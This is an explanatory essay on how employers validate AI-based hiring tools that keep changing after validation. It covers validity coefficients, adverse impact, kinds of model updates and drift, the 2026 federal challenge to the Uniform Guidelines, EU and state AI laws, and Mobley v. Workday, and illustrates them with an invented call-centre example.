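# Validating hiring tests and models that keep changing after validation

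## Validation, and the ways a hiring model changes

In personnel selection, validation means gathering evidence that a test or other hiring tool measures or predicts something that matters on the job. Industrial psychologists have been doing this for over a century. In the most familiar kind of study, an employer tests a group of people, waits to see how well they do at work, and compares their test scores with their job performance. If the employer later changes the test, the study describes only the old version, and it is an open question how much of the result applies to the new one.

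Older hiring tests changed only occasionally. The psychologist Nancy Tippins testified to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) on behalf of the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), the field's professional body. In *Testimony of Nancy T. Tippins*, she said that employers traditionally updated an assessment when the job or the applicants had changed substantially, or when there was evidence that the test had been compromised. Many AI-based assessments run on platforms that can update the scoring algorithm whenever new data come in. Someone then has to document the validity of each version, and the employer ends up comparing applicants who were scored by different algorithms.

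A similar question arose in the 1980s, when publishers converted many multiple-choice tests from paper to computer and employers used both formats side by side. Tippins, Oswald and McPhail (2021), in *Scientific, Legal, and Ethical Concerns About AI-Based Personnel Selection Tools*, recall that the equivalence of the two formats was a primary concern at first, and that it took time to learn which features made a difference, such as time limits or whether people typed an answer or picked one. With a model that its owner updates every quarter, the question of equivalence comes up four times a year rather than once.

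Employers still have practical reasons to use such models. Tippins and colleagues mention an employer that received 500,000 CVs a year for its sales jobs. Reading them at a minute each would take one person more than 1,000 working days.

### An invented call centre

In this invented example, a call centre receives 2,000 applications a year and hires 150 people. Each applicant answers six questions in a recorded interview, and a transcription tool turns the recording into text. A language model, a general-purpose AI system for reading and writing text, rates each answer according to a written instruction called the prompt. A formula that engineers fitted to the records of past employees then combines the six ratings into a score from 0 to 100. Applicants who score 70 or more get an offer, and for simplicity they all accept. Twelve months after hire, a supervisor rates each new agent's work.

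A version of this system is one fixed combination of weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), prompt, settings, input processing and cutoff that turns an application into a decision. The company ran a proper validation study of version A before using it, and did not change the model during the study. For a year, version A scored every applicant in the background while recruiters who could not see the scores hired 150 people by interview, as before. The company waited another twelve months for the last of the supervisors' ratings and found a correlation of .30 between scores and ratings. It then started using version A and began updating the model every quarter.

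No version stays in use long enough for the company to learn from that version's own hires how well it predicts. A version that lasts three months scores about 500 applicants and leads to 37 or 38 hires. Suppose version B goes live in April and version C replaces it in July. The last person hired under B, at the end of June, is rated a year later, just as version G is about to replace version F.

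### Criteria, and what r = .30 means

The call centre's model is formally a selection procedure, meaning any test, score, interview or model that an employer uses as a basis for hiring, promotion or a similar decision. The term's broad meaning comes from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which four US federal agencies adopted jointly and whose legal standing the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) disputes. Official questions and answers from 1979 extended the term to application forms, education requirements and performance in a probationary period. It doesn't cover attracting applicants, so a model that places job advertisements probably isn't a selection procedure. A model that only summarises CVs probably is one if recruiters rely on the summaries to decide whom to call.

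The criterion is the job outcome that the employer compares with the scores. The call centre uses supervisors' ratings; others use absences, accidents, sales, or whether a person stays a year. Developers of machine-learning models often use the criterion twice. They first train the model on it, adjusting the model until its output fits the records of past employees. They then check its predictions on people left out of the training, perhaps a random fifth of the data. Some developers have no real outcome to use and instead train the model on how closely people resemble a group of "good" employees. Tippins warned against interpreting the resulting scores as predictions of job performance without more evidence.

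The validity coefficient, r, is the correlation between scores and criterion. It runs from −1 to 1, and at 0 there is no linear relation between the two. A value of .30 sounds poor, since its square is .09: the scores account for 9 per cent of the variance in ratings. For a hiring decision a different calculation is more useful. If scores and performance follow the usual bell curve, and the employer hires from the top, then

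average performance of hires = r × average score of hires,

with both averages in standard deviations above the mean applicant. The top 7.5 per cent of applicants (150 of 2,000) average 1.89 standard deviations above the mean on the score. At r = .30 they should therefore perform 0.57 standard deviations better than the average applicant would have.

If the call centre hired at random, about 75 of its 150 new agents would do better than the median applicant. With version A, where r = .30, the number is about 108. If r fell to .20, it would be about 97, or roughly eleven fewer good hires a year. That loss is worth preventing, and I doubt any manager would notice it by walking round the floor. The coefficient is weak guidance for a single applicant. Someone who scores exactly at the cutoff still has about a one-in-three chance of performing below the median.

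Developers of machine-learning models often report other figures, such as mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between predicted and actual outcomes. Tippins saw two ways to make these results comparable with older ones. The profession could agree on conversions, or developers could correlate the model's scores with a criterion, as is traditional. The second way requires no agreement and also gives a common measure for successive versions of a model.

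### Three kinds of study

Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer may support a selection procedure with a criterion-related, content or construct validity study. The call centre's two-year comparison is criterion-related because its data show that scores predict, or correlate with, important elements of job performance.

A content study checks whether the hiring procedure resembles the job. Suppose analysts find that agents spend most of the day explaining bills while they search a customer's account. The company could have applicants take a simulated call about a disputed bill, with a mock account on the screen, and ask experienced agents whether it represents the important parts of the job. The company wouldn't have to wait a year for ratings to do this kind of study.

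A construct study tests whether scores measure a particular trait. If the analysts also find that agents must stay patient with angry callers, the company could try to show that its scores measure patience. It would check whether the scores rise and fall with established measures of patience and have little to do with things like how fast a person talks. It would also need evidence that patience is important in the job.

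Tippins told the EEOC that most validation of AI-based assessments is criterion-related because most of the algorithms are developed by machine learning on a criterion. Experts could in theory judge a model's content, but in many cases it has too many variables for anyone to relate each one to the job. Tippins was also skeptical of using construct studies to support a forecast, since agreement between two measures of customer service shows that they are related but not whether either predicts future performance.

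Psychologists now tend to treat validity as a single thing supported by evidence from several sources, rather than dividing it into three. SIOP's *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018) takes this position. The American Psychological Association approved the *Principles* as an official statement, and SIOP supplemented it in 2023 with advice on AI-based assessments. On this view, the evidence supports a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. The Uniform Guidelines already contain some of this idea, since under them evidence that is good enough for pass/fail screening may be insufficient for ranking the same applicants by the same scores.

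"A validated model" is therefore shorthand. Version A's study supports using its scores to choose agents for this call centre. It gives much less support for using them to choose team leaders, and it did not examine version B. The newer view also seems more practical for a procedure that keeps changing, because it lets the employer consider each piece of evidence separately. If the language model changes, the analysis of agents' daily work still applies, but the correlation of .30 may not hold.

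### Adverse impact

Professionally, every selection procedure needs validity evidence, but the legal pressure to produce it has come mainly from group differences in selection rates. A procedure has adverse impact if it selects members of one race, sex or ethnic group at a substantially lower rate than members of another. Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer whose procedure has no adverse impact need not conduct a validity study. If there is adverse impact, the employer generally has to validate the procedure, change it to eliminate the impact, or find another lawful justification for it.

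The usual test of "substantially" is the four-fifths rule. Enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap can also count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. Tippins noted that most psychologists in the field use statistical tests alongside the rule.

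Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the call centre, and it hires 80 of the men and 70 of the women. The hiring rates are 8 and 7 per cent, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is .88. If an update then shifts four of the 150 jobs from women to men, the rates become 8.4 and 6.6 per cent and the ratio drops to .79, just under the .80 threshold. Such an update could leave r almost unchanged.

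### What changes in a model

An update deliberately replaces one version with another, though the person making it may not think of it that way. The most orderly kind is scheduled retraining, in which engineers repeat the original training on newer or larger data at fixed dates. Each quarter, about 37 more of the call centre's agents reach twelve months, and the engineers add their ratings to the data and refit the formula that combines the six answers. The new data cover only people who passed an earlier version, although retraining tends to feel like maintenance because the design stays the same.

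With continuous learning, the model updates whenever a new outcome arrives instead of on set dates, so an applicant at ten o'clock may be scored by a different version from an applicant at eleven. Tippins was worried about this sort of updating. It is hard to reconcile with the standardised scoring conditions that employers should maintain under the Uniform Guidelines, or with SIOP's requirement that an AI-based assessment give consistent scores when a person takes it again. It can also produce hundreds of versions a year, most of them with no hires to study.

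Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples. The company might ask recruiters to grade 500 old interview answers and then train the language model to grade as they do. This changes the part of the system that reads the answers, whereas the quarterly refit changes only the formula at the end. Training on the recruiters' grades also adds a second criterion, their opinion of a good answer, which nobody has compared with job performance.

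Editing a model's prompt requires no training. For example, someone who notices that the model marks down short answers might add an instruction to disregard length. The edit takes a minute and may leave no record, but it can affect every later score.

The vendor may also move to a new base model, the general-purpose language model that the product runs on. The prompt, formula and cutoff stay the same, but the ratings that go into the formula now come from a different model. An employer may have no say in when this happens and may not even hear about it. Tippins and colleagues argue that many, if not most, AI-based selection tests lack adequate transparency and documentation. They cite a 2020 review of 18 vendors by Raghavan and colleagues, which found that vendors were generally not very forthcoming about their practices.

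Changes to the software that prepares a model's input are easy to miss. A new transcription tool may drop hesitations that the old one kept, or make fewer mistakes with regional accents. In systems that read CVs, a new parser may extract the text of a two-column page in a different order. The model then receives different text even though it hasn't changed. If the old transcription tool made most of its mistakes on speakers with one accent, those speakers' scores are likely to change the most.

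Finally, the employer can move the cutoff. This doesn't change the scores or their correlation with performance, but it changes who gets hired and can change the adverse impact. Suppose two groups of equal size have average scores that differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. If the top 7.5 per cent of all applicants pass, the lower-scoring group's selection rate is about 68 per cent of the other group's. If half of all applicants pass, it is about 85 per cent. The same scores can therefore fail the four-fifths rule at one cutoff and satisfy it at another. Under the Uniform Guidelines, a cutoff should normally fit reasonable expectations of proficiency in the workforce, so an employer that changes the cutoff needs to justify the new one.

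Several of these changes can arrive in a single release, and then it is hard to tell which of them moved the scores.

Many updates may do little harm to accuracy. Tippins and colleagues observe that different machine-learning algorithms often make highly similar predictions, and they expect data quality to matter more than the choice of algorithm. But two equally accurate versions can still disagree about many applicants. Two versions could each predict performance at r = .30, with scores that correlate at .80. If each picked 150 of the 2,000 applicants, only about 80 people would be on both lists, on the same bell-curve assumption as before. The other 70 or so on each list would be picked only if that version was running that quarter.

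Drift is a separate problem. The version stays the same, but the applicants, the job or their relation to the scores changes. The call centre might hand its simple billing questions to a chatbot, so that agents get only the difficult calls. Applicants might start to rehearse their answers with AI tools, until nearly all of them have the polish that once set good candidates apart. In either case, the original r = .30 may no longer hold. Paper tests drifted too, so changes in the job or the applicant pool were among the traditional reasons for revising them.

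Before an update goes live, an employer can run the old and new versions on the same past applications and see where they disagree. It can't test for drift this way, because drift shows up only in data from new applicants and, a year later, in the ratings of new hires. Freezing the model doesn't prevent drift. The study of Version A would still cover the model in use, but the job and applicants in that study would resemble the current ones less each year. Employers often retrain on recent data to address this.

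## What the law asks for when a validated procedure changes

US federal law sets no date or event after which an employer must revalidate a hiring model. Revalidation usually comes up when someone shows that the model selects one group at a lower rate than another. The employer offers its validity study in defence, and the other side asks which version of the model the study covered.

### The three steps of a disparate-impact case

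Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) the Supreme Court applied it to practices that look neutral. Duke Power required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held the requirements unlawful anyway. Lawyers call this kind of claim disparate impact. It starts from gaps in selection rates, which personnel psychologists call adverse impact.

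The Court made such cases harder to win in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), about an Alaskan salmon company whose cannery workers were mostly non-white and whose other workers were mostly white. The workers had to identify the specific practice that caused the disparity and persuade the court that the employer's business justification was inadequate. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress required the employer to prove its justification, but workers still had to identify the practice.

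The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion hostile to how agencies have applied this law, lays out the resulting sequence, now in section 2000e-2(k) of title 42 of the US Code. The person suing must first demonstrate that the employer uses a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact. The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer does so, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

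Validation belongs to the second step. The statute doesn't mention validity studies or define "job related" or "business necessity", but the usual proof is a study showing that scores predict performance. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court found such a study inadequate, partly because the company had studied its tests in some jobs and used them in others without analysing whether the jobs were alike. An employer that studies version A of a test and hires with version F has a similar problem, except that the test has changed rather than the job.

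A changing model also complicates the first step. Suppose that in one quarter 250 men and 250 women apply to the call centre, which hires 21 of the men and 16 of the women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is .76, which is below four-fifths. But if the model treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 40 per cent of the time. If every quarter had the same results, the gap would become statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level only after six quarters, and by then the company would have used six versions of the model.

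It therefore matters whether a court treats the versions as one practice or six. Under section 4D of the Uniform Guidelines, when the numbers are too small to be reliable, agencies may consider a procedure's impact over a longer period, or its impact elsewhere when used in the same manner in similar circumstances. Both options assume that the procedure stayed the same. Title VII itself lets a court treat a whole decision-making process as one practice if the person suing can show that its elements cannot be separated for analysis. That provision suits a process whose parts are used together, such as a test and an interview, but it doesn't settle how to treat successive versions of one procedure. An employer can easily separate the versions if it logged which one scored each applicant, but not otherwise.

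An employer might argue at the first step that its six versions were six separate practices, each with too few hires to prove anything. It would then have trouble at the second step using version A's study as evidence for all six. To pool the hires from all six versions, the person suing has to argue that the versions are essentially the same, which makes it harder to object that the employer studied only one.

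At the third step, the versions that an employer has retired become possible alternatives. Section 3B of the Guidelines similarly says that when two available procedures are substantially equally valid for a purpose, the employer should use the one with the lesser adverse impact. Suppose version C replaces version B, and the women's ratio falls from .88 to .79 while accuracy appears unchanged. A rejected applicant can then point to B as an alternative. The Office of Legal Counsel insists that an alternative match the challenged practice in cost as well as effectiveness, but going back to B would cost the company very little unless the vendor has withdrawn the base model that B ran on. It would be harder for the applicant to show that B predicts performance as well as C, because nobody yet has supervisors' ratings for the people hired under either. The company can't just raise the women's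 scores, because Title VII forbids adjusting test scores or cutoffs by race or sex.

### What section 5K leaves open

Section 5K of the Uniform Guidelines covers the age of a validity study. An employer that has shown validity for "a particular selection procedure" in a job need not perform additional studies until the existing one is due for review under section 3B. There are "no absolutes" in determining whether a study is outdated, and the employer should consider all circumstances concerning the study, including the validation strategy, along with changes in the relevant labour market and the job.

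Section 3B doesn't set a review date either. It lets an employer keep using a validated procedure until the procedure "should reasonably be reviewed for currency", and readers have to go back to 5K for the meaning of currency.

The list does not include changes in the procedure itself. This omission probably mattered little in 1978, because a test was typically a printed booklet with a scoring key, and anyone who revised it knew they had produced a new edition.

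One way to fill the gap is to rely on the phrase "all circumstances", since the version the employer studied is surely a circumstance concerning the study. On this reading, an update is one more factor the employer weighs in deciding whether a study is outdated. A new base model would count for much more than a refit that hardly changes anyone's score. The employer also keeps the benefit of the first sentence, which lets the study stand until there is reason to review it.

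The first sentence also supports a stricter reading, because the relief from further studies covers only a particular procedure. If version F is a different procedure from version A, the employer has never shown that F is valid. In the same way, a company that replaced a typing test with a personality questionnaire would have no study of the questionnaire, rather than an outdated one. On this reading, the only question is whether A and F are the same procedure. The Guidelines contain no test for that, and their definition of a selection procedure is too broad to help.

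The stricter reading fits the words better, but it gives absurd results if every small edit creates a new procedure. Considering "all circumstances" handles small edits sensibly, but works less well when almost nothing of the studied version is left. A workable compromise is to rely on 5K only if the evidence about A still describes how F scores people. The employer would have to show that it does, because under the statute the employer bears the burden of showing that the practice is job related.

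Two other provisions allow such an argument. Under section 5A, agencies will evaluate new strategies for showing validity as psychologists come to accept them, and section 5C states that the Guidelines' provisions on validation are consistent with generally accepted professional standards. An employer that follows a recognised method for linking a new version to an old one therefore has a stronger case than one that merely asserts the two are alike. The same provisions can also count against an employer, because Nancy Tippins's testimony that someone has to document the validity of each version is evidence of what the profession expects.

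Section 5E of the Guidelines, which requires standardised conditions, is easier to apply. It most naturally means that people competing for the same openings should be assessed with the same version. If the call centre fills a training class from applications that arrive in March and April, and version B replaces version A on 1 April, applicants for the same seats will be assessed with different versions. The company can avoid this by switching versions between classes, or by scoring the March applications with B as well.

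Under Section 5E, employers should also carry out validity research under conditions that make it as adequate and accurate as possible. The call centre held version A fixed during its study. If it had updated the model every quarter during the background year, its r = .30 would have been a blend of four correlations, one for each version, and would not have described any single version.

Section 5J is the most useful provision for an employer that wants to use a new version before it has all the evidence of validity. It permits interim use of a procedure that lacks full support if the employer already has substantial evidence of validity and, where technically feasible, has a study under way that should supply the remaining evidence within a reasonable time. Version B seems a good candidate for interim use. The study of A, together with evidence that B scores people in much the same way,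 could count as substantial evidence, and the company could begin collecting ratings for the people it hires under B.

The company replaces every version before supervisors have rated the people hired with it, so it would always have a study in progress but never a finished study of the version in use. Section 5J presumably wasn't meant as a permanent arrangement, since the study has to produce the missing evidence within a reasonable time. The studies would also be weak, because with 37 hires a true correlation of .30 would reach statistical significance less than half the time, even before accounting for the company having hired only high scorers.

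If such a study is not technically feasible, section 6B applies instead, and the employer must either modify a scored procedure with adverse impact to remove that impact or justify using it in some other lawful way. Interim use is also at the employer's own risk, because if the study fails to show validity, section 5J does not give the employer a defence in a lawsuit or relieve it of any federal obligation.

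Section 7A allows employers that buy their models to rely, in some circumstances, on validity studies by the publisher or by other users, and publishers have a professional obligation to provide sound evidence. But the employer remains responsible for complying with the guidelines. If a vendor studied its product two years ago and has changed the base model three times since, the employer has to explain why that study covers the current version, and the vendor may be the only one who knows what changed.

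### The 2026 challenge to the Guidelines

In 2026 the federal government began withdrawing the Guidelines altogether. On 9 June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, told the EEOC that the commission's version of disparate-impact law was unconstitutional. The Office argued that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so employers who fear liability will watch the racial results of their hiring and make decisions because of race. Its main example was *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court held that New Haven had violated Title VII by discarding the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better.

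The Office of Legal Counsel would keep the three steps but change what each side has to show. An employer would only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and selection procedures would be presumed job-related. Employers could be liable only for irrational or arbitrary practices with no plausible connection to the job. The person suing would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an alternative would serve the employer equally well.

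On this reading, the call centre could defend F without mentioning A's study, because rating interview answers is a plausible way to choose people who talk to customers, whichever version does the rating. If business necessity instead requires real evidence that scores relate to performance, the company needs that evidence for F.

The Office also objected to the paperwork. It counted 34 items of documentation that the Guidelines class as essential for a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study. Examples include a full description of the criteria and how the employer measured them, the averages and spread of scores, and any statistical corrections. A competent researcher would already have most of this after calculating a correlation, so the count overstates the work involved in a single study. The objection is stronger for a model that changes every quarter,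 because 34 items for each of four versions come to 136 a year, even if many are copies.

The constitutional argument is harder to assess. A law that pushes employers to monitor racial totals is in tension with one that forbids them to act on race, as the Supreme Court acknowledged in a 2015 housing case. But the Office drew its lenient standard largely from that case and a 2026 decision on voting rights, and neither concerned hiring tests. The Office's list of requirements presumed to be job-related includes aptitude tests and high-school graduation, which are close to the two requirements the Court struck down in *Griggs*. The Office answers that *Griggs* involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination. Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race, and it introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. That reading of the history is fair, but the *Griggs* Court expressly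 considered consequences and not simply motive.

Agencies began acting on the opinion within weeks. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets rules for federal hiring, issued an interim rule removing references to the Guidelines from its regulations. According to OPM, federal employment practices must still be job-related, professionally developed and based on sound job analysis. In *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, NT Lakis gives 31 July as the rule's effective date and expects limited practical impact on private employers.

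The Department of Labor rescinded its rules for federal contractors, effective 26 October. The rules rested on a 1965 executive order that President Trump had revoked in January 2025, and they included the department's own copy of the Uniform Guidelines, as Crowell & Moring's *OFCCP Completes Overhaul of Federal Contractor Compliance Framework* notes. The EEOC has a separate copy, at 29 CFR part 1607, so HR Daily Advisor's *DOL Guts OFCCP Regulations* is mistaken in describing the rescinded rules as the only ones that contained the Guidelines. When the department proposed the change, Fred Satterwhite, writing for the consultancy DCI, pointed out that it would not affect how the EEOC or other agencies used the Guidelines.

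The EEOC's copy matters most to private employers, and the agency plans to remove it in two parts. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the agency listed November 2026 for final action on the interpretive part, which covers how to validate a procedure, and January 2027 for that action to take effect. The record-keeping part will take longer because it must go through public comment, and the law firm Seyfarth notes that the agency classed it as economically significant. By October the EEOC had sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. There was no news of a final rule by early December, but readers can check the Federal Register for one.

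Critics object to the EEOC's wider retreat from enforcement as well as to the loss of the text. Democratic congressman Bobby Scott wrote to the agency's chair, Andrea Lucas, accusing it of abandoning its statutory duty by deciding to stop enforcing Title VII's ban on disparate-impact discrimination.

Removing the Guidelines doesn't end disparate-impact claims, because Congress wrote the three steps into Title VII and an agency cannot repeal them. Private applicants can still sue, and the Office of Legal Counsel's opinions do not bind the courts that hear these cases. *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements*, from the law firm Littler, adds that disparate-impact claims remain available under state law. States can keep or strengthen their own rules whatever the EEOC does.

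National Law Review points out that the Guidelines protected employers as well as burdening them, which the Office of Legal Counsel largely passes over. The defence of business necessity comes from the statute, but the Guidelines supplied an accepted method of proving it, and courts may or may not continue to find that method persuasive. Employers whose models change lose two specific protections. In section 5K, a federal agency told employers that they need not repeat a good study without a reason, and in section 5J it allowed them to use a procedure while the evidence was still coming in. An employer in court after the rescission could still argue for both ideas, but without a current regulation to support them. It would be unwise to discard validation records because of the withdrawal, since a judge may still want to see them.

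### Laws that define or date a change

European legislators wrote the EU's AI Act of 2024 with learning systems in mind, and it includes a definition that the Guidelines lack. The act classes AI systems for recruiting or selecting people as high-risk. Before selling or using such a system, the provider (usually the developer) must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the act's requirements, including those on data quality, accuracy, documentation and human oversight. Providers of hiring systems do this check themselves, without an outside inspector.

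Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines one as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that affects compliance with the requirements, or as a change in the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications under Article 43(4).

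The call centre's quarterly refit could qualify if the original assessment described it, how the engineers would do it and what performance to expect. A vendor's unannounced move to a new base model would not qualify, and would require a new assessment if it affected compliance. An employer that makes a substantial modification itself, which might include rewriting a prompt, takes on the provider's duties. The definition is much clearer than section 5K, but the requirements do not include a correlation between scores and job performance, so a system could stay in conformity through a dozen planned refits while nobody knew whether it still picked good agents.

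Colorado's legislature borrowed the idea for its 2024 AI act and tied it to discrimination. The act defined an "intentional and substantial modification" as a deliberate change that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. The deployer, here the employer, had to complete an impact assessment every year and also within 90 days of such a modification becoming available. Changes from a system's continued learning did not count if the deployer or its contractor had predetermined them in the initial impact assessment and the technical documentation included them.

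Under this exemption, updates with the same result could be treated differently. If a prompt edit pushed the women's hiring ratio below four-fifths, and the risk was foreseeable, the company would need a new assessment. If the model's predetermined learning caused the same drop, the company could wait for the yearly assessment. The 90-day limit is also long for a model with quarterly versions, since a version may be on its last day of use when its assessment is due.

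The EU's duties for hiring systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. Colorado's legislature postponed the start of its act from February to June 2026. This section describes the 2024 wording of both laws, so anyone who has to comply with either needs the current text.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, takes a simpler approach based on the calendar. An employer may use an automated employment decision tool only if an independent auditor has completed a bias audit of it within the past year. The audit compares selection or scoring rates across sex, race and ethnic groups, and the employer must publish a summary. The law sets no minimum ratio between groups' rates, and the auditor need not check whether scores predict performance.

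New York's rule is better suited to catching drift than the effect of an update, because it requires a new audit after a year whether or not the model has changed. An audit that the call centre obtained in January would still be valid in December, three versions later. The fixed schedule does at least prevent the employer from postponing the check by describing a change as minor. But a yearly audit based on past applicants may combine results from several versions, so that three good quarters hide a bad one.

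California does not require employers to test automated-decision systems for bias on a fixed schedule. Its Civil Rights Council's rules, in force since 1 October 2025, apply the state's employment discrimination law to these systems. Under the rules, evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant in a discrimination case. So are the quality, efficacy, recency and scope of the testing, its results, and the employer's response to them.

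An update gives lawyers grounds to dispute a test's "recency". If the call centre tested version A in January and used version D to reject an applicant in November, her lawyer can argue that the test was neither recent nor within scope. If the company has checked that A and D score nearly everyone alike, it can say so in reply. California's approach comes closest to the better reading of section 5K because it lets the weight of old evidence depend on how much has changed since, but it gives employers less certainty in advance than the European definition does.

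### One tool or many: *Mobley v. Workday*

A federal lawsuit in California against Workday, whose software many employers use to take and process applications, involves the question of whether a changing tool is one practice. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none. He sued Workday rather than the employers. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent by screening applicants.

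In May 2025 she preliminarily certified a collective action on the age claims, which allows people in a similar position to receive notice and join. The collective covers applicants aged 40 and over who applied through the platform since September 2020 and were denied employment recommendations. Workday had said that its software was used to reject 1.1 billion applications in that period.

Workday objected that these people had different qualifications and had applied to different employers, which used its tools in different ways. The judge found that the alleged use of Workday's AI recommendation system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants was enough of a common policy. In July 2025 she held that the collective also included people screened with the AI features of HiredScore, a company Workday had bought only in 2024 and whose technology it described as separate.

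These rulings suggest that a vendor can't defeat a group claim at the outset by showing that its product varied between customers or grew over the years. But preliminary certification has a low threshold, and the judge did not decide whether the tools disadvantaged older applicants, or whether five years of changing software counted as a single practice for proving that they did.

Most of the 2026 federal changes also do not affect this claim, because it is brought under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. The Uniform Guidelines have never applied to that act, and the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left disparate impact under it out of its opinion. The defence is also different, because an employer can rely on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier to show than business necessity. A validity study would help to show that a factor was reasonable, but the other side could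 again ask which version of the procedure the study covered.

After the evidence has been gathered, a defendant can ask the court to break up a collective action. If Workday did so by arguing that its customers had used materially different models, the court would need to know which model scored each applicant, and when.

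## Recording what was validated and sorting the changes

An employer can say which model scored an applicant only if it kept a record of each version. A good record lets someone else rebuild the version, give it the same application and get the same score, or at least a score within the version's normal variation.

### What goes in the record

The call centre owns the formula that combines the six ratings, so it can save the formula's weights in a file. The language model runs on the provider's computers, so the call centre can record only the model's name and snapshot, a dated copy that the provider promises not to change. Providers often also offer a general name that points to the newest snapshot. A company that uses the general name may switch versions without anyone there doing anything.

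The record should include the sampling settings and the exact prompt, with any sample answers and the required reply format. One sampling setting, temperature, controls how much chance enters a language model's choice of each next word. At temperature 0 the model should always choose the most likely word, but hosted models can still answer the same question differently from one call to the next. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four language models at temperature 0 on 210 résumés for 14 jobs, and ran each résumé 20 times to allow for this variation.

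Such variation can decide who gets a job. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), chatbots repeatedly rated résumés for three jobs, and some were far more consistent than others. Ratings from one ChatGPT setting had a standard deviation of 1.5 points for a finance job and 2.0 for a human-resources job. If the call centre's scores had a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, an applicant who averaged 72 would fall below the cutoff of 70 about one time in six. The record should therefore state how many times the model scores each answer and how the software combines the results.

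Input processing covers the transcription tool and its release number, the audio format, and how the software handles silences and very long answers. The record should also include the dates when the cutoff applied.

The record should also cover how people use the score, though this isn't strictly part of the version. Recruiters might see a number, a ranked list or only a pass or fail, and they may or may not be allowed to overrule it. Roy and colleagues cite research that linked shorter employee tenure to managers overruling test-based recommendations. If the call centre starts to allow this, its hires may do worse with the same software, and someone reading the results later could wrongly blame an update.

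### Section 15 and the printed test

Under section 15 of the Uniform Guidelines, *Documentation of impact and validity evidence* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2000), a report on a criterion-related study must describe the procedure completely or attach it. For a commercial test, the employer gives the title, form and publisher. Those details identified a printed test precisely, because "Form B" always meant the same questions and scoring key. A name and vendor identify a hosted product much less precisely, since the product may have had four versions in a year.

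Other parts of section 15 apply better. The employer must report the weights it gives to different parts of a procedure, the validity of the weighted total, how it will use the scores and how it set the cutoff. Each refit of the call centre's formula changes those weights, so on a strict reading it makes the last report out of date.

The most serious gap is in the raw data that the employer should keep for each person in the study. The list includes the test score, the criterion score, age, sex, race or ethnic group, and experience on the job, but not the person's answers. Without the recordings of the 150 people in version A's study, the company can never find out how version B would have scored them. However, the source data should not include names, and a voice can identify a person almost as well as a name. Illinois also requires employers that use AI to analyse video interviews to delete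 an applicant's video within 30 days if the applicant asks.

Employers that buy their models may not be able to get all the essential information. Under Section 15, a report that lacks it is incomplete unless the employer shows that the information was unavailable because of circumstances beyond its control. A company whose vendor won't name its base model could try this argument. The other side would answer that the company chose the vendor and could have required disclosure in the contract.

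SIOP's 2023 advice, *Considerations and Recommendations for the Validation and Use of AI-Based Assessments*, covers what section 15 leaves out. It says that if an algorithm changes over time, the documentation should state how often and under what conditions it changes, and which versions give comparable scores. The call centre might write that engineers refit the formula every quarter, that the vendor may replace the language model at 60 days' notice, and that scores from versions A to C are comparable with one another but not with scores from D. A recruiter would then know not to compare a 74 from March with a 74 from November if version D came into use in between. The company still has to decide how close two sets of scores must be to count as comparable.

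### How many decisions an update reverses

Computer scientists use the term predictive churn for the share of cases on which an old and a new model make different predictions. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of a model with 90 per cent accuracy and a successor with 91 per cent. If the successor keeps every correct prediction and fixes a few errors, the two disagree on 1 per cent of cases. If all the successor's errors fall on cases that the old model got right, they disagree on 19 per cent. According to *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), churn can't exceed the sum of the two error rates, but developers can't infer it from accuracy and have to measure it separately.

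In hiring, the overall churn figure can mislead when both versions reject nearly everyone. In the earlier example, churn is 7 per cent even though the two versions agree on only about 80 of their 150 picks. The company should therefore count changes among the people selected as well as among all applicants.

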